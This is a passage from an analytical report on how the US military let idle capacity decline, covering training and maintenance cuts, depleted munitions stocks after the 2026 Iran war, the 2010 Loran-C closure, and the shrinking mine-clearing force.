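Base upkeep was less visible than training and lost funding sooner. Singer told Congress that when operation and maintenance money runs short, repairs to buildings and runways are usually among the first things to suffer. In 1994 the Pentagon was spending about 25 percent less per square foot than its average since 1980. By the end of the decade the neglect had begun to affect training. Brookings describes commanders who had to choose between letting their bases deteriorate and taking money from training to repair them. As a result, many Army units cut their tank training by about 20 percent, and some large exercises did not take place. Units in key regions overseas, and those that would reinforce them first, still had enough money to train.

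The operation and maintenance account pays for both roof repairs and tank exercises, so Congress can protect the account without protecting training. Singer argued that, because of fixed costs, the Pentagon would need more money per person just to keep readiness where it was until it closed surplus bases and repair depots.

### The automatic cuts of 2013

The cuts of 2013 came much faster. Congress failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit, and automatic cuts, or "sequestration", took effect on 1 March, five months into the fiscal year. According to McCullough (2014), Pentagon leaders had avoided planning for the cuts for more than a year because they assumed Congress would never let them happen. The White House had exempted military pay. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of GAO's findings, operation and maintenance accounted for 55 percent of the $37 billion the Pentagon lost, procurement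 for 26 percent and research for 16 percent.

The Air Force had seven months to find its savings. Military Times' *Reduced flying hours forces grounding of 17 USAF combat air squadrons* (2013) reported on an internal memo that cut $591 million from flying for the rest of the year, or more than 44,000 hours at roughly $13,000 an hour. The Air Force grounded 17 of its 62 operational squadrons for three months and sharply reduced flying in ten more. It also cancelled or scaled back its part in 32 of 48 large exercises, affecting 283 units and 13 countries, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Report outlines how sequestration affected Air Force*. Nearly half of the Air Force's fighter squadrons in Europe stopped flying, as U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Command squadrons affected by sequestration* (2013) announced.

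Both the Air Force and the Army tried to protect the units they expected to use. General Mike Hostage, who led Air Combat Command, said in a statement carried by Air Force Reserve Command that the Air Force had traditionally not kept some units readier than others, because it might have to respond to a crisis within hours or days. It was now accepting the risk that its combat aircraft might not be ready for a new crisis. The Army reduced training for every unit except those deployed or stationed overseas, according to ClearanceJobs (2014). General Rogers had made much the same choice with soldiers in the 1970s.

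This is the clearest case in the record of cutting training to save money, since the funds were lost to a deficit law rather than spent on operations. US forces were still fighting in Afghanistan, so it was not quite peacetime, and the war helps explain why deployed units kept their training money.

The Air Force also gave up other things before training. Michael Donley, its civilian head, said in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Cutting Readiness* that the service had protected people and readiness until the automatic cuts forced it to consider other options. It later moved $208 million back into flying hours, about a third of what it had taken out. The Pentagon sent most of its civilian staff home without pay for six days, saving an estimated $1.2 billion. GAO's *Sequestration* (2013) found that such steps had softened some of the immediate effects on the Pentagon's mission. A later GAO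 review concluded that some effects were hard to measure and that the Air Force expected to reach its longer-term readiness goals late.

### The Navy collisions of 2017

In June and August 2017 two US destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in Asian waters, and 17 sailors died. Cruiser and destroyer crews must pass regular tests to stay certified in skills such as seamanship. In September 2017 GAO told Congress that 37 percent of these certifications for crews based in Japan had expired by June, more than five times the share two years earlier.

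These front-line crews lost practice because the Navy kept them so busy. Ships based in the United States had set training periods before they deployed, but ships based in Japan had none because the Navy expected them to be available almost all the time. A count of steaming days would have made their crews look experienced. The collisions therefore suggest that training gives way when something more urgent needs the same ships and people, even in the units a service values most. They are only weak evidence that governments neglect idle forces.

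### The shortfalls of 2026

Operations also explain much of the Army's shortfall of $4 billion to $6 billion in the spring of 2026, which led to the cancelled courses and reduced flying described in the first section. The corps that bore much of the burden lost nearly $292 million from its training budget in late April, as Winkie reported in *Iran war spending drains US military budgets, triggering cancelled trainings, delayed maintenance*. The Army's medical school cancelled dozens of courses. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, told Congress that his 2026 budget had not allowed for the war with Iran and that he had to limit exercises and flight training.

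The best-documented part of the Army's shortfall is money the Department of Homeland Security owed it for support at the southern border, which the Army had provided on the understanding that it would be repaid. According to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)*, the department owed $1.4 billion, and the Army would have to cut flying hours and training rotations as a direct result. In the Senate hearing transcribed in Rev's *Army Budget Hearing*, Senator Jack Reed said the Army was nearly $2 billion short of money for readiness, largely for the same reason. Both statements came from Democrats, who had a political reason to blame the department. But WOKV, a local broadcaster, also reported that the Army expected to get back nearly $2 billion, which would be between a third and a half of the whole shortfall.

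No public breakdown exists for the rest of the shortfall. Officials told Beynon that the war, the border mission, National Guard deployments in American cities and rising personnel costs all contributed to it. Personnel costs could have reduced training even without a war, so operations do not explain the whole shortfall. None of these officials named a cut in the Army's budget as a cause. A defence official told Winkie that the services often run short of money near the end of the fiscal year in September, but that in 2026 the shortfall came months early.

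In September 2026, Air Force leaders said the service had a $14 billion shortfall in its supply of aircraft parts (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say*). General John Lamontagne, the service's second-ranking officer, had told Congress in April that it had historically funded aircraft upkeep at about 85 percent of the required amount. The figure was 86 percent the year before, and the Air Force wanted 93 percent for 2027, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Seeks $3.2 Billion Plus-Up to Improve Aircraft Readiness*.

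A rough calculation suggests that this habit alone could have produced a gap of that size. The Air Force's 2027 request included $24.7 billion for aircraft upkeep. If that covers 93 percent of the requirement, the full requirement is about $27 billion, and funding only 85 percent of it would leave $4 billion a year unmet. Three or four such years would add up to $14 billion. The Air Force may count the gap differently, and some unmet needs disappear when it retires an aircraft, so this calculation shows only that the gap could have arisen without a war.

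Some of the underfunding was deliberate. Congress had capped the 2025 defence budget, and the Air Force left $1.5 billion of spare parts out of its request to protect other programmes, including future aircraft, according to TWZ's *Hundreds Of Air Force Aircraft Risk Grounding*. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon had done the opposite, giving up new weapons to keep its existing units in good order. The war then added to costs, and the Air Force plans to spend part of its 2027 parts money on transport aircraft returning from the Iran operation, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *More Parts Key to Bringing Up C-5’s Low Readiness Rate*.

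Missing parts also make more work for mechanics. Lamontagne described a repair in which a mechanic spends two hours removing a part from another aircraft, two hours fitting it, and two more replacing the borrowed part when a new one arrives, so a two-hour job takes six. Pilots then have fewer aircraft to fly. Fighter pilots were getting less than half of their intended nine flights a month, according to Defense Daily's *USAF “Focus Right Now Is Readiness,” Acting Vice Chief Says*. John Venable, a retired colonel at a think tank run by the Air Force's supporters' association, said that pilots now fly under 120 hours a year, down from an average of over 200 in the 1980s. A shortage of working aircraft can therefore reduce pilots' practice even if nobody cuts their allotted flying hours.

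The recovery will be slow even with full funding. In Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Fixing Air Force Readiness Will Take Years, Top General Says*, Major General John Klein estimated that contractors would need about two years to produce the parts, which is close to the delay Cuda described for the 1970s. Klein also said it takes five to seven years to develop a seasoned mechanic.

### How closely readiness follows spending

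The Air Force's mission-capable rate has followed the defence budget only loosely.

| When | Air Force aircraft able to fly their missions |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 66% |
| Late 1980s | about 80% |
| 1993 | 87% |
| About 1998 | just under 75% |
| 2024 | 62% |

The figures for 1980 and 1993 come from Singer, those for the late 1980s and about 1998 come from Brookings, and the 2024 figure comes from Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Seeks Massive Budget Boost for Fund*. The Air Force declined to release its 2025 rate.

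The rise during the 1980s fits the growth in spending, but the record in 1993 came after several years of falling budgets. Parts bought before the cuts were probably still arriving. The force was also shrinking, and Singer noted that when the military disbands units faster than it disposes of their equipment, the remaining units can tolerate a larger backlog of repairs. The rate in 2024 was lower than in 1980, even though the United States was spending far more on defence after inflation. The aircraft of 2024 were much older, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that a larger budget reliably improves readiness.

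The early 1990s cuts fell mainly on new weapons and also on base upkeep, whereas training suffered quickly in 2013 and 2026. Much of the difference seems to be due to how long there was to find savings. Cancelling weapons saves money slowly, and the Pentagon had years in the 1990s, while the services had only months in 2013 and 2026. The spare parts missing from the 2025 request do not fit this pattern, because the Air Force left them out of an ordinary annual budget, when it had time to consider alternatives. It did so partly to pay for aircraft that did not yet exist.

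## Inventory counts of munitions in peace and war

The spare parts that the Air Force left out of its 2025 request would have gone into aircraft that fly every week, whereas a missile bought for a major war may never be used. Armed forces keep *war reserve stocks*, meaning the ammunition, fuel and parts they store for use in a war. The ammunition is a purer example of idle capacity than training hours are, because it has no use until fighting begins.

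Cuts to ammunition save money slowly, so governments that neglect it in peacetime are more likely to do so when choosing what to buy each year than when money suddenly runs short.

### How planners set a requirement

Nobody knows how much ammunition the next war will take, so planners work from assumptions about its length, the number of targets and the rate of fire. GAO's *Defense Ammunition* (1996) describes the American method. Each service starts from the national strategy and from what regional commanders want to achieve against likely enemies. It takes into account how much ammunition its supply system can move, then adds more for training, testing and any crisis that follows the first.

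Estimates of how many munitions a war will require depend heavily on planners' assumptions. Suppose they expect an enemy to fire ten ballistic missiles a day for 40 days, and the defenders launch two interceptors at each. They need 800 interceptors. If the war lasts 80 days, they need 1,600. If the interceptors also perform so poorly that it takes four to stop each missile, they need 3,200. All of these assumptions are reasonable. According to Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?*, electronic warfare and barrage attacks can shift a weapon's chance of a kill by 50 percent in either direction, and the Pentagon's "requirements" are only rough estimates.

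A munitions shortage is measured against a strategy, so a government can turn a shortage into a surplus by changing its planning assumptions, even if the stockpile stays the same. Between fiscal 1992 and 1994, the US Army's war reserve requirement fell 74 percent, from 2.5 million tons to 650,000. The reduction reflected a real change in the threat. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Pentagon had stopped planning for a global war against it and now planned for two regional wars at nearly the same time.

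### Missiles against ships and aircraft

Even after planners set a requirement for munitions, these must compete for procurement money with the ships and aircraft that fire them. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explain in *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* that a ship or aircraft operates in full view for about 30 years, and its visibility helps to deter enemies, while a missile stays in a bunker until it is needed for a war or expires. The Pentagon has therefore often used munitions as *bill payers*, its term for programmes that it cuts to fund higher priorities.

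The purchase records partly support this. Park found in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the United States bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year over roughly the past decade. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost 12 years. The Navy has used Tomahawks heavily since 1991, firing them from ships and submarines at targets on land. Purchases of interceptors for Patriot, the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, averaged 225 a year.

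The JASSM, a stealthy air-launched cruise missile, does not fit the pattern. It too sits in storage and was not used in combat until 2018, but the Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for the past decade. Evidently a munition can survive budget pressure even when it is out of sight and unused, as the Army's divisions in Germany did in the 1970s. Perhaps the Air Force protected the JASSM because it expected to need the missile on the first night of a major war.

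### A large stockpile in poor order

By tonnage, the United States appeared very well supplied with ammunition in the mid-1990s. In September 1994 its military services held over 5 million tons, worth about $80 billion. GAO judged that about $31 billion of it exceeded what the services said they needed for two regional wars and several years of training. The Army had 517 times as many of one type of carbine cartridge as it required. The Marine Corps was storing about 3 million rounds usable only in a machine gun it had withdrawn from service.

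The same services were short of 752 of their 2,781 types of ammunition. The shortages came to $60 billion, slightly more than the value of all the usable ammunition in store. The 42 items with the highest unit cost accounted for $32 billion of that. The services had plenty of cheap old rounds but too few expensive new ones. Managers said they could cope with substitutes and planned purchases, and GAO agreed that the services generally had enough for their wartime needs, which were by then much smaller.

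Munitions stocks, like military units, can look complete on paper but not be ready for use. In March 1995, about 29 percent of the top-priority items for wartime could not be issued because they needed inspection or repair, or could not be repaired. The main database listed about 6,600 lots as overdue for inspection, but records that the managers trusted more showed about 68,000. A commander who relied on the database would not have known that most of these inspections were overdue.

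The backlog grew because the depots had more work and less money. The Army looks after most of the stockpile for all the services. After the Gulf War and the withdrawals from Europe, a million tons came back to its depots, twice what they had shipped out, much of it in small broken lots that take longer to count and inspect. Meanwhile, the Army cut the depots' budget and staff, partly because ammunition had to compete with its other needs. Managers put receiving and shipping first, and inspections fell behind. The Pentagon treated buildings and runways much the same way in those years.

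The services also had little reason to clear out ammunition they did not need. They paid nothing for storage, so giving up old shells saved them no money and left them with a smaller reserve. GAO suggested charging them a storage fee, but the Pentagon rejected the idea, disputed GAO's definition of excess and called the existing arrangement satisfactory. In 1995 Congress set a legal minimum for spending on the care of ammunition, and the depots managed a complete inventory that year. One year is limited evidence, but it suggests that a spending minimum can protect work that otherwise loses out to other priorities in the budget.

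### Factories without spare capacity

A country can hold fewer missiles if its factories can quickly make more. But spare factory capacity also sits idle in peacetime, and the United States deliberately gave up much of it. In 1993 William Perry, then the deputy defence secretary, told arms executives at a gathering that became known as "the Last Supper" to merge or diversify, since smaller budgets would not support them all. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5. According to CSIS, the remaining firms organized for efficient production at peacetime rates because surge capacity looked unnecessary and wasteful.

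*Surge production* is the most a factory can make by running extra shifts with its existing tools. Pentagon budget documents list this rate alongside two lower ones: the output of a single eight-hour shift five days a week, and the minimum needed to keep a production line open. For the newest Patriot interceptor, the surge rate is 2,000 a year and the actual rate is about 650. That gap overstates the reserve capacity, because a manufacturer has to hire people and find more parts before it can increase production. Lockheed Martin, which makes the interceptor, plans to reach 2,000 a year only by 2030.

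Delivery is slow even without a surge. Cancian and Park put the wait between contract and delivery at two to four years. Park gives the JASSMs in the 2027 budget as an example. The Pentagon will need about six months to sign a contract, the first missile should arrive 36 months later, and the rest will follow over another 11 months, for a total of about 53 months. Budgets from before fiscal 2024 paid for the missiles that reached American depots in 2026, and no decision in 2026 could increase their number by much.

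European militaries depend on the same production lines. Poland has ordered 821 JASSMs in the past five years, and the Netherlands has ordered 120, along with 175 Tomahawks. About half of each year's Patriot production goes to foreign buyers, and CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that the Swiss threatened to choose another system when they heard that theirs might come late. Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriot interceptors since 2022 and reportedly has few left. President Volodymyr Zelensky was seeking 300 more before winter, nearly half a year's output. Eighteen countries besides the United States use the Patriot. Sharing a supplier spares each country the cost of its own factory, but when one large customer goes to war, the others gradually run short too.

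### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took hold in April after 39 days. Fighting had resumed by July, with Iran firing at a lower rate. During the ceasefire, the analysts Cancian and Park began publishing estimates of the remaining munitions. Inventories are secret, so they add up the deliveries in budget documents, assume that a missile lasts 20 years, deduct 5 percent for training and tests, and subtract known use and transfers. To estimate use during the war, they combine official figures with data from Gulf countries and past patterns of firing.

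| Munition | Stock before the war | Used by the April ceasefire | Used by November | Expected return to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (interceptor) | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about two-thirds | mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD (interceptor) | about 360, later put at 452 | 190–290 | about half | end of 2029 |
| SM-3 (ship-launched interceptor) | 410 | 130–250 | – | early 2029 |
| Tomahawk | over 3,100 | over 1,000 | about a third | late 2030 |
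| JASSM | large | about 1,100 | about a third | several months to a year |
| PrSM (Army ground-launched missile) | small | about 45% | – | several months to a year |

The April figures are from CSIS, as reported in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) for the Army's weapons and in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) and *Part 3* (2026) for the Navy's. The November shares are from J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), which summarizes Cancian and Park's latest count. Park projected the dates in the last column in May, so they do not account for the later fighting.

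Estimates for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot, show how uncertain these counts are. The April figures implied that 70 to 170 interceptors were left. By late July, after more firing, Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reported a CSIS estimate of 234 to 278. The stock appeared to grow because the estimate of its original size had changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* gives a prewar stock of 452 interceptors, and newer budget documents showed deliveries that older ones had not expected until 2027. News reports in August still put the loss at nearly 80 percent. The PrSM count is also unclear, since an Army official reportedly said the entire stock was gone and other officials denied it.

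Patriot estimates have been steadier. US forces fired roughly 27 to 37 interceptors a day for 39 days. They receive about 325 a year, so the campaign used three to four and a half years of deliveries. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reported that fewer than 1,000 were left by July.

US forces nevertheless did not run out of weapons. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but a week into the war its launches had fallen by 90 percent. Once Iran's air defences were down, American aircraft switched to ordinary bombs fitted with guidance kits. The United States has plenty of these bombs. They cost less than $100,000 each and deliver a 1,000-pound payload accurately, as does a JASSM cruise missile costing $2.6 million.

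Fletcher (2026) points out in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* that the plentiful weapons reach less than 300 miles, so aircraft have to fly much closer to the target. That worked over Iran, but China has far stronger air defences, which would take much longer to wear down. The weapons that shoot down ballistic missiles have no cheap substitute. Cancian and Park concluded in November that the United States had enough munitions to fight Iran again but expressed "great concern" about a war with China.

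The last column of the table shows the effect of earlier budgets. US forces fired about as many JASSMs as Tomahawks, but the JASSM stock should recover within a year because the Air Force had ordered so many before the war, while the Tomahawk stock will take until late 2030. Money is no longer the obstacle to rebuilding stocks, since the administration asked for $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a wartime supplement. The Navy raised its Tomahawk request to 785.

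### Why the stocks were low

One explanation is that the small stocks were a reasonable response to a smaller threat. After the Cold War the United States had no equal and expected its defence budget to fall, so, in CFR's account, it chose to build the best weapons rather than the most. It also expected the wars it planned for, against Iraq and North Korea, to be short. The 1996 audit supports this explanation rather than neglect, since the Army cut its requirement openly, for a stated reason, and still had more ammunition than it could inspect.

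The explanation works less well for later years. Tomahawk orders stayed small even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the first Trump administration named great-power rivalry as the main danger in 2017. The Navy bought only 55 in the year before its request for 785. Cancian and Park's account of munitions as bill payers fits this period better, and Brookings agrees that the services rarely give munitions priority. However, Cancian and Park list neglect as only one of six causes, and they say the need for larger stocks became clear and pressing only when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By then it was too late to add many missiles before 2026.

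In *The US Munitions Crisis Goes Back Further than Iran* (2026), Katherine Thompson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, blames the shortage on American promises to defend more countries than the United States can supply. She argues that new money will only lead to another shortage unless Congress protects the stocks by law. A president can give away weapons from American stocks in an emergency, and Congress used to cap such gifts at $100 million a year. Thompson's *Can We Please Talk About Why We Are in a Missile Shortage?* (2026) recounts how Congress raised the cap to as much as $14.5 billion for Ukraine.

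Her case against the transfers to Ukraine is the weaker half of her argument. Cancian and Park went through the Pentagon's list of 102 kinds of equipment that Ukraine had received and found only four that US forces had used in the air war with Iran. The important one was Patriot. Ukraine received 600 Patriot interceptors, some of them from European stocks or straight from the factory, while US forces fired more than 1,500 at Iranian targets. Ukraine received no THAADs, Tomahawks or JASSMs.

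Thompson's claims about the wars are better supported. In 2025 US forces reportedly fired 150 THAAD interceptors during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, more than a year and a half of production. The earlier campaign against the Houthis in Yemen used at least 135 Tomahawks, more than a year and a half of purchases at 86 a year. Stocks shrink when use exceeds purchases, and the government both bought too few Tomahawks and fired too many in successive campaigns.

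None of these accounts compares spending on munitions with spending on ships and aircraft in both lean and good years, which would be the fairest test of whether munitions are cut first. The purchase figures show that some munitions were neglected for a decade in which budgets were often generous, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole reason.

### Whether low stocks weaken deterrence

A depleted stock matters less if it does not tempt anyone to attack, and Brookings argues that it probably does not. There is no known stock level below which deterrence fails, because nobody can say how long a war would last or how many missiles it would take. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan might fail within a week, while a blockade might last months with less shooting. An attacker would also have to guess who would strike first, whose satellites and communications would survive, whether the war would spread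 or turn nuclear, and which side's economy would give way. Any of these could outweigh a shortage of interceptors. Park adds that China has not fought a war since 1979, when it did badly, and has now watched American forces perform well.

Leon Panetta, the former defence secretary, has called this a "dangerous moment" because rivals may doubt that the United States can stop them. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, notes that the interceptors guarding allies in the western Pacific are of the same types that US forces used against Iran. An enemy that knows roughly how many remain could plan to use them up first with cheap missiles and drones.

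Brookings argues persuasively that there is no specific number of missiles at which a shortage becomes dangerous, but its argument is about whether a war would start. It is less reassuring about how a war would go, and Brookings itself wants larger stocks. Shortages can also limit a country's own military options. According to CFR, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in 2026 because of a lack of interceptors.

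## Two cases of backups retired after a newer system arrived

A backup method competes for money with a newer system that does the same job better, while ammunition and training compete with other things a military wants. Once ships navigate by satellite, an older method is useful only if the satellites fail, and each year without a failure makes its cost harder to defend. A human fallback unit would be in the same position after machines took over guarding or policing. The United States retired two such backups, a radio navigation network in 2010 and its last minesweepers in the Persian Gulf in 2025, and a war tested the second decision about six months later.

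### How Loran-C worked

Loran-C was a network of land-based radio stations that ships and aircraft used to find their position. The United States established it in 1957, and the Coast Guard ran it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the official notice of its closure, a receiver measured the slight difference in how long pulses took to arrive from different stations.

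Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If two stations send a pulse at the same moment and a ship receives one pulse 100 millionths of a second before the other, the ship is 30 kilometres nearer to the station whose pulse arrived first. On a chart, the places where this is true form a curve called a hyperbola. Another pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the curves cross. The real stations sent their pulses in turn, so the receiver first subtracted the known delays.

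GPS also works by timing radio signals, but they come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. It is more accurate than Loran-C and covers the whole world. However, its signals are very faint at ground level, so a cheap jammer can block them nearby. Loran-C's transmitters were on the ground, some with a power of more than a megawatt, according to NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era*, and they used a much lower frequency. Interference that blocked GPS would probably have left Loran-C working. This independence protects against common-mode failure.

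Many GPS users need the time rather than their position. Mobile phone networks, for example, use the satellites' clocks to synchronize their equipment. Loran-C stations had caesium atomic clocks, so their signals could supply accurate time too.

### The advice to keep it

The companies that made Loran-C receivers had switched to GPS by the early 1990s, and a decade later the old receivers were almost impossible to find, even second-hand. Congress still gave the civil aviation agency $159 million between 1997 and 2006 to turn the network into *eLoran*, an enhanced version. An eLoran receiver can use every station in range, and the stations broadcast corrections that improve its accuracy. In trials in Boston Harbor, 95 percent of measured positions were within about 16 metres of the true position.

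In August 2006 the Department of Transportation asked a panel of experts whether the country still needed the network. Bradford Parkinson, who had led the original GPS programme and had no obvious reason to favour an older system, chaired the panel. The panel unanimously advised the government to finish eLoran and keep it for 20 years as the national backup to GPS (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009, *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran*).

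The panel found that each agency had considered only its own needs. Airlines could fall back on ground beacons, ships on buoys and harbour pilots, and phone companies on local clocks that stayed accurate for a few seconds to several hours. Each group could reasonably say it would cope without Loran. The panel found that only eLoran could serve all of them at once, but no single group needed it enough to justify the whole cost, and no agency would claim to own it.

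| Item | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Finishing eLoran, including four new transmitters | $143 million |
| Closing the existing network | $146 million |
| Running the network with its 2006 staff | $37 million a year |
| Running it with fewer staff | $15 million to $20 million a year |
| Overdue repairs, mostly in Alaska | $289 million |

The panel described eLoran as free because finishing it would cost about as much as closing the old network, but that comparison leaves out running costs and repairs. In the panel's worst case, the government would keep spending $37 million a year, plus another $20 million a year for the first five to eight years. The total over 20 years would be $840 million to $900 million, roughly $700 million more than closing the network. That is still a modest price for a national backup, because it averages about what the government was already spending each year.

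The panel expected GPS failures to come mainly from local jamming, which could do substantial economic damage but would probably pose little risk to life. Soon after it reported, Navy technicians in San Diego accidentally jammed GPS for about three hours. The jamming disrupted shipping and some aircraft, shut down two mobile phone base stations and a pager network for emergency workers, and degraded at least 150 other base stations. Nobody was hurt. The technicians noticed their own mistake. The agencies searching for the source took about 36 hours to narrow it down to one area, which was the wrong one.

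A committee of senior officials accepted the panel's advice in March 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security announced the decision in February 2008. The government did not publish the panel's report until 2009, according to GPS World's *Loran Study Finally Unleashed*.

### The closure in 2010

About a year after announcing that it would keep the network, the same department removed the network's funding. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) quoted a spokesman who called Loran-C "antiquated" and said that only a small part of the population used it. The Obama administration claimed in *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings*, its list of proposed cuts for 2010, that closing Loran-C would save $36 million in the first year and $190 million over five years. It argued that GPS was better and had replaced Loran-C, and that several agencies already had backups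 for their critical uses. It added that the closure would not stop the country from building a national backup later.

The same list included a second engine for the F-35 fighter, which the Pentagon had been developing in case the main engine failed. The administration wanted to end that programme because the main engine was progressing well. The saving was much bigger, at $465 million a year, but in both cases officials treated the main system's good performance as a reason to stop paying for the backup.

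The claimed savings from closing Loran-C were also smaller than they seemed. If the panel's estimate was right, closing the stations would cost as much as the first four years of savings. But the government could spread the dismantling over many years, and it would avoid most of the overdue repairs.

The government's better argument was that the existing network could not have backed up GPS for most people, because they had no receivers. Parkinson and his colleagues agreed that eLoran receivers existed only as prototypes and that most users would not buy one voluntarily. They blamed this on the government's indecision, since manufacturers would not invest in a signal that might soon disappear. Companies had told the panel that they could sell a combined GPS and eLoran receiver for under $100 if they made 100,000. The government therefore cited low use, a poor test of a backup in any case,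 as a reason to close a network that few people would adopt until the government promised to keep it open.

In October 2009, Congress allowed the closure if the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need the network as a backup to GPS. Both did, but the Coast Guard said in its closure notice that Homeland Security was still studying whether important industries needed a single national backup. The main signal went off the air on 8 February 2010, and all 24 American stations were due to stop by October. That month, Congress passed a law ordering the department to finish the study.

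Politics may have affected the timing of the closure. Hawaii Reporter, which supported it, called Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska Loran-C's greatest backer. Alaska had six of the stations, which accounted for most of the repair costs. Stevens lost his seat in November 2008, a few months before the administration proposed the cut.

### Attempts to build a replacement

Congress soon reconsidered. A law of December 2014 temporarily barred the Coast Guard from dismantling what was left of LORAN-C, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, the government's history of the legislation. Another law, signed exactly six years after the signal ended, replaced that ban and let the Coast Guard work with companies and universities on a backup, possibly eLoran.

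In December 2015 the second-ranking officials at the defence and transportation departments wrote to members of Congress that they were working on an eLoran service for timing. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for such a backup to GPS, welcomed the letter in *US to Build eLoran Timing, then Navigation Network to Complement GPS Timing* (2015). The promised service was not built, and RNTF blamed bureaucratic infighting in *$10M Funds GPS Backup Tech Demo* (2018). Congress had by then provided $10 million to demonstrate possible backups.

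In December 2018 a law required the transportation secretary to set up a land-based timing system that would work when GPS did not. The requirement was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the secretary had to act only if Congress provided the money. By April 2025 the chairman of the House transportation committee, Graves, was urging the department to let a private company build eLoran, because that would need government radio frequencies but no government construction money. Advocates were still arguing for a backup in December 2026, in RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home*.

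The administration was right in 2009 that closing Loran-C did not prevent the country from building something else. NTIA's *Inventory of Complementary, Alternative, and Augmentative PNT Solutions* (2025), from the agency that manages the government's radio frequencies, covers systems in space, on land and inside users' equipment that could support or replace GPS. Some of them may be better than eLoran. But the government closed the old network before choosing a successor, and sixteen years later it still had no national one, despite three laws and several promises. Parkinson and his colleagues had warned that the network would be cheap to keep but expensive to re-establish. The country has not yet had a long nationwide GPS failure, so it is still unclear how much the lack of a national backup matters.

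### Celestial navigation

The US Navy also gave up celestial navigation, a much cheaper backup to GPS, and then brought it back. A sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon. With the exact time and a printed almanac, that angle places the ship somewhere on a line, and sightings of two or more stars fix its position to within a mile or two. Nobody can jam this method, but it requires a clear sky, is too imprecise for entering a harbour, and cannot replace GPS for phone networks.

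The Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended its remaining training in 2006. The Navy resumed teaching the subject to ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy brought back short lessons in 2015, by which time the Navy was worried about jamming and cyberattacks against GPS.

The training cost little more than classroom time, so money cannot have been the main reason for dropping it. Confidence in GPS is a better explanation. The training was easy to restore compared with Loran, partly because civilian maritime schools still taught the subject, which international rules required merchant officers to know. Instructors and textbooks were therefore available outside government, whereas a radio network has no similar reserve there once its stations close.

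### How navies clear mines

Sea mines either float on a cable anchored to the seabed or lie on the bottom. Some explode when a ship touches them, and others when they detect its noise or magnetic field. Navies clear them by hunting or sweeping. In minehunting, a crew searches with sonar, inspects each suspicious object and destroys the mines one at a time. In minesweeping, a ship or helicopter tows either cables with cutters that free anchored mines or a device that imitates a ship's noise or magnetic field to set off nearby mines.

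Beginning in the 1980s, the US Navy built 14 crewed Avenger-class ships to clear mines. They have wooden hulls and run quietly so that they can work near or even among mines without setting them off. They carry sonar, cutters and a tethered, remote-controlled underwater vehicle. In the early 1990s they helped clear more than 1,000 mines that Iraq had laid off Kuwait.

Their replacement is a set of equipment carried by the littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. The ship stays outside the minefield and sends in robotic boats, underwater vehicles and helicopters to find and destroy the mines. This keeps the crew out of the most dangerous water and lets the Navy use the ship for something else when there are no mines to clear.

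Both methods are slow. A single mine can take hours to clear, according to maritime security expert Scott Truver in *Is the U.S. Navy ready to clear sea mines* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public.

### The decline of the US mine force

Mines have done more damage to the US Navy since the Second World War than all other weapons combined, sinking or crippling 15 ships. Yet mine warfare receives less than 1 percent of the Navy's budget, according to Truver. *The Mine Gap*, a highly critical essay from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, attributes the decline of the Navy's mine warfare capability to the end of the Soviet threat, tighter budgets and a lack of political support. Mine clearance lacked backers as influential as those of aircraft carriers and submarines. American leaders could also count on European allies, who had helped clear mines in both wars against Iraq.

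In 2006 the Navy closed its Mine Warfare Command and divided the work among other commands. According to the essay, this was decisive because none of those commands had mines as its main job and the specialists lost the admiral who had argued for their budget. That is one critic's interpretation, but Loran had a similar problem because it served several agencies and belonged to none of them.

By the end of 2007 the Navy had also retired all 12 of its Osprey-class coastal minehunters, which it had commissioned during the 1990s. The youngest had served for only about eight years. Greece, Egypt and Taiwan later took several of them, so the ships were evidently still usable.

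The Navy was counting on the littoral combat ship, but the first one did not join the fleet until 2008, and it did not declare the mine-clearing equipment ready for service until 2023. According to FPRI, the robotic boats repeatedly broke down in testing, and the sensors worked poorly in shallow or murky water like that of the Persian Gulf. Preparing for one mission could take six hours. During an exercise from Bahrain, a towing bracket snapped and left a robotic boat adrift.

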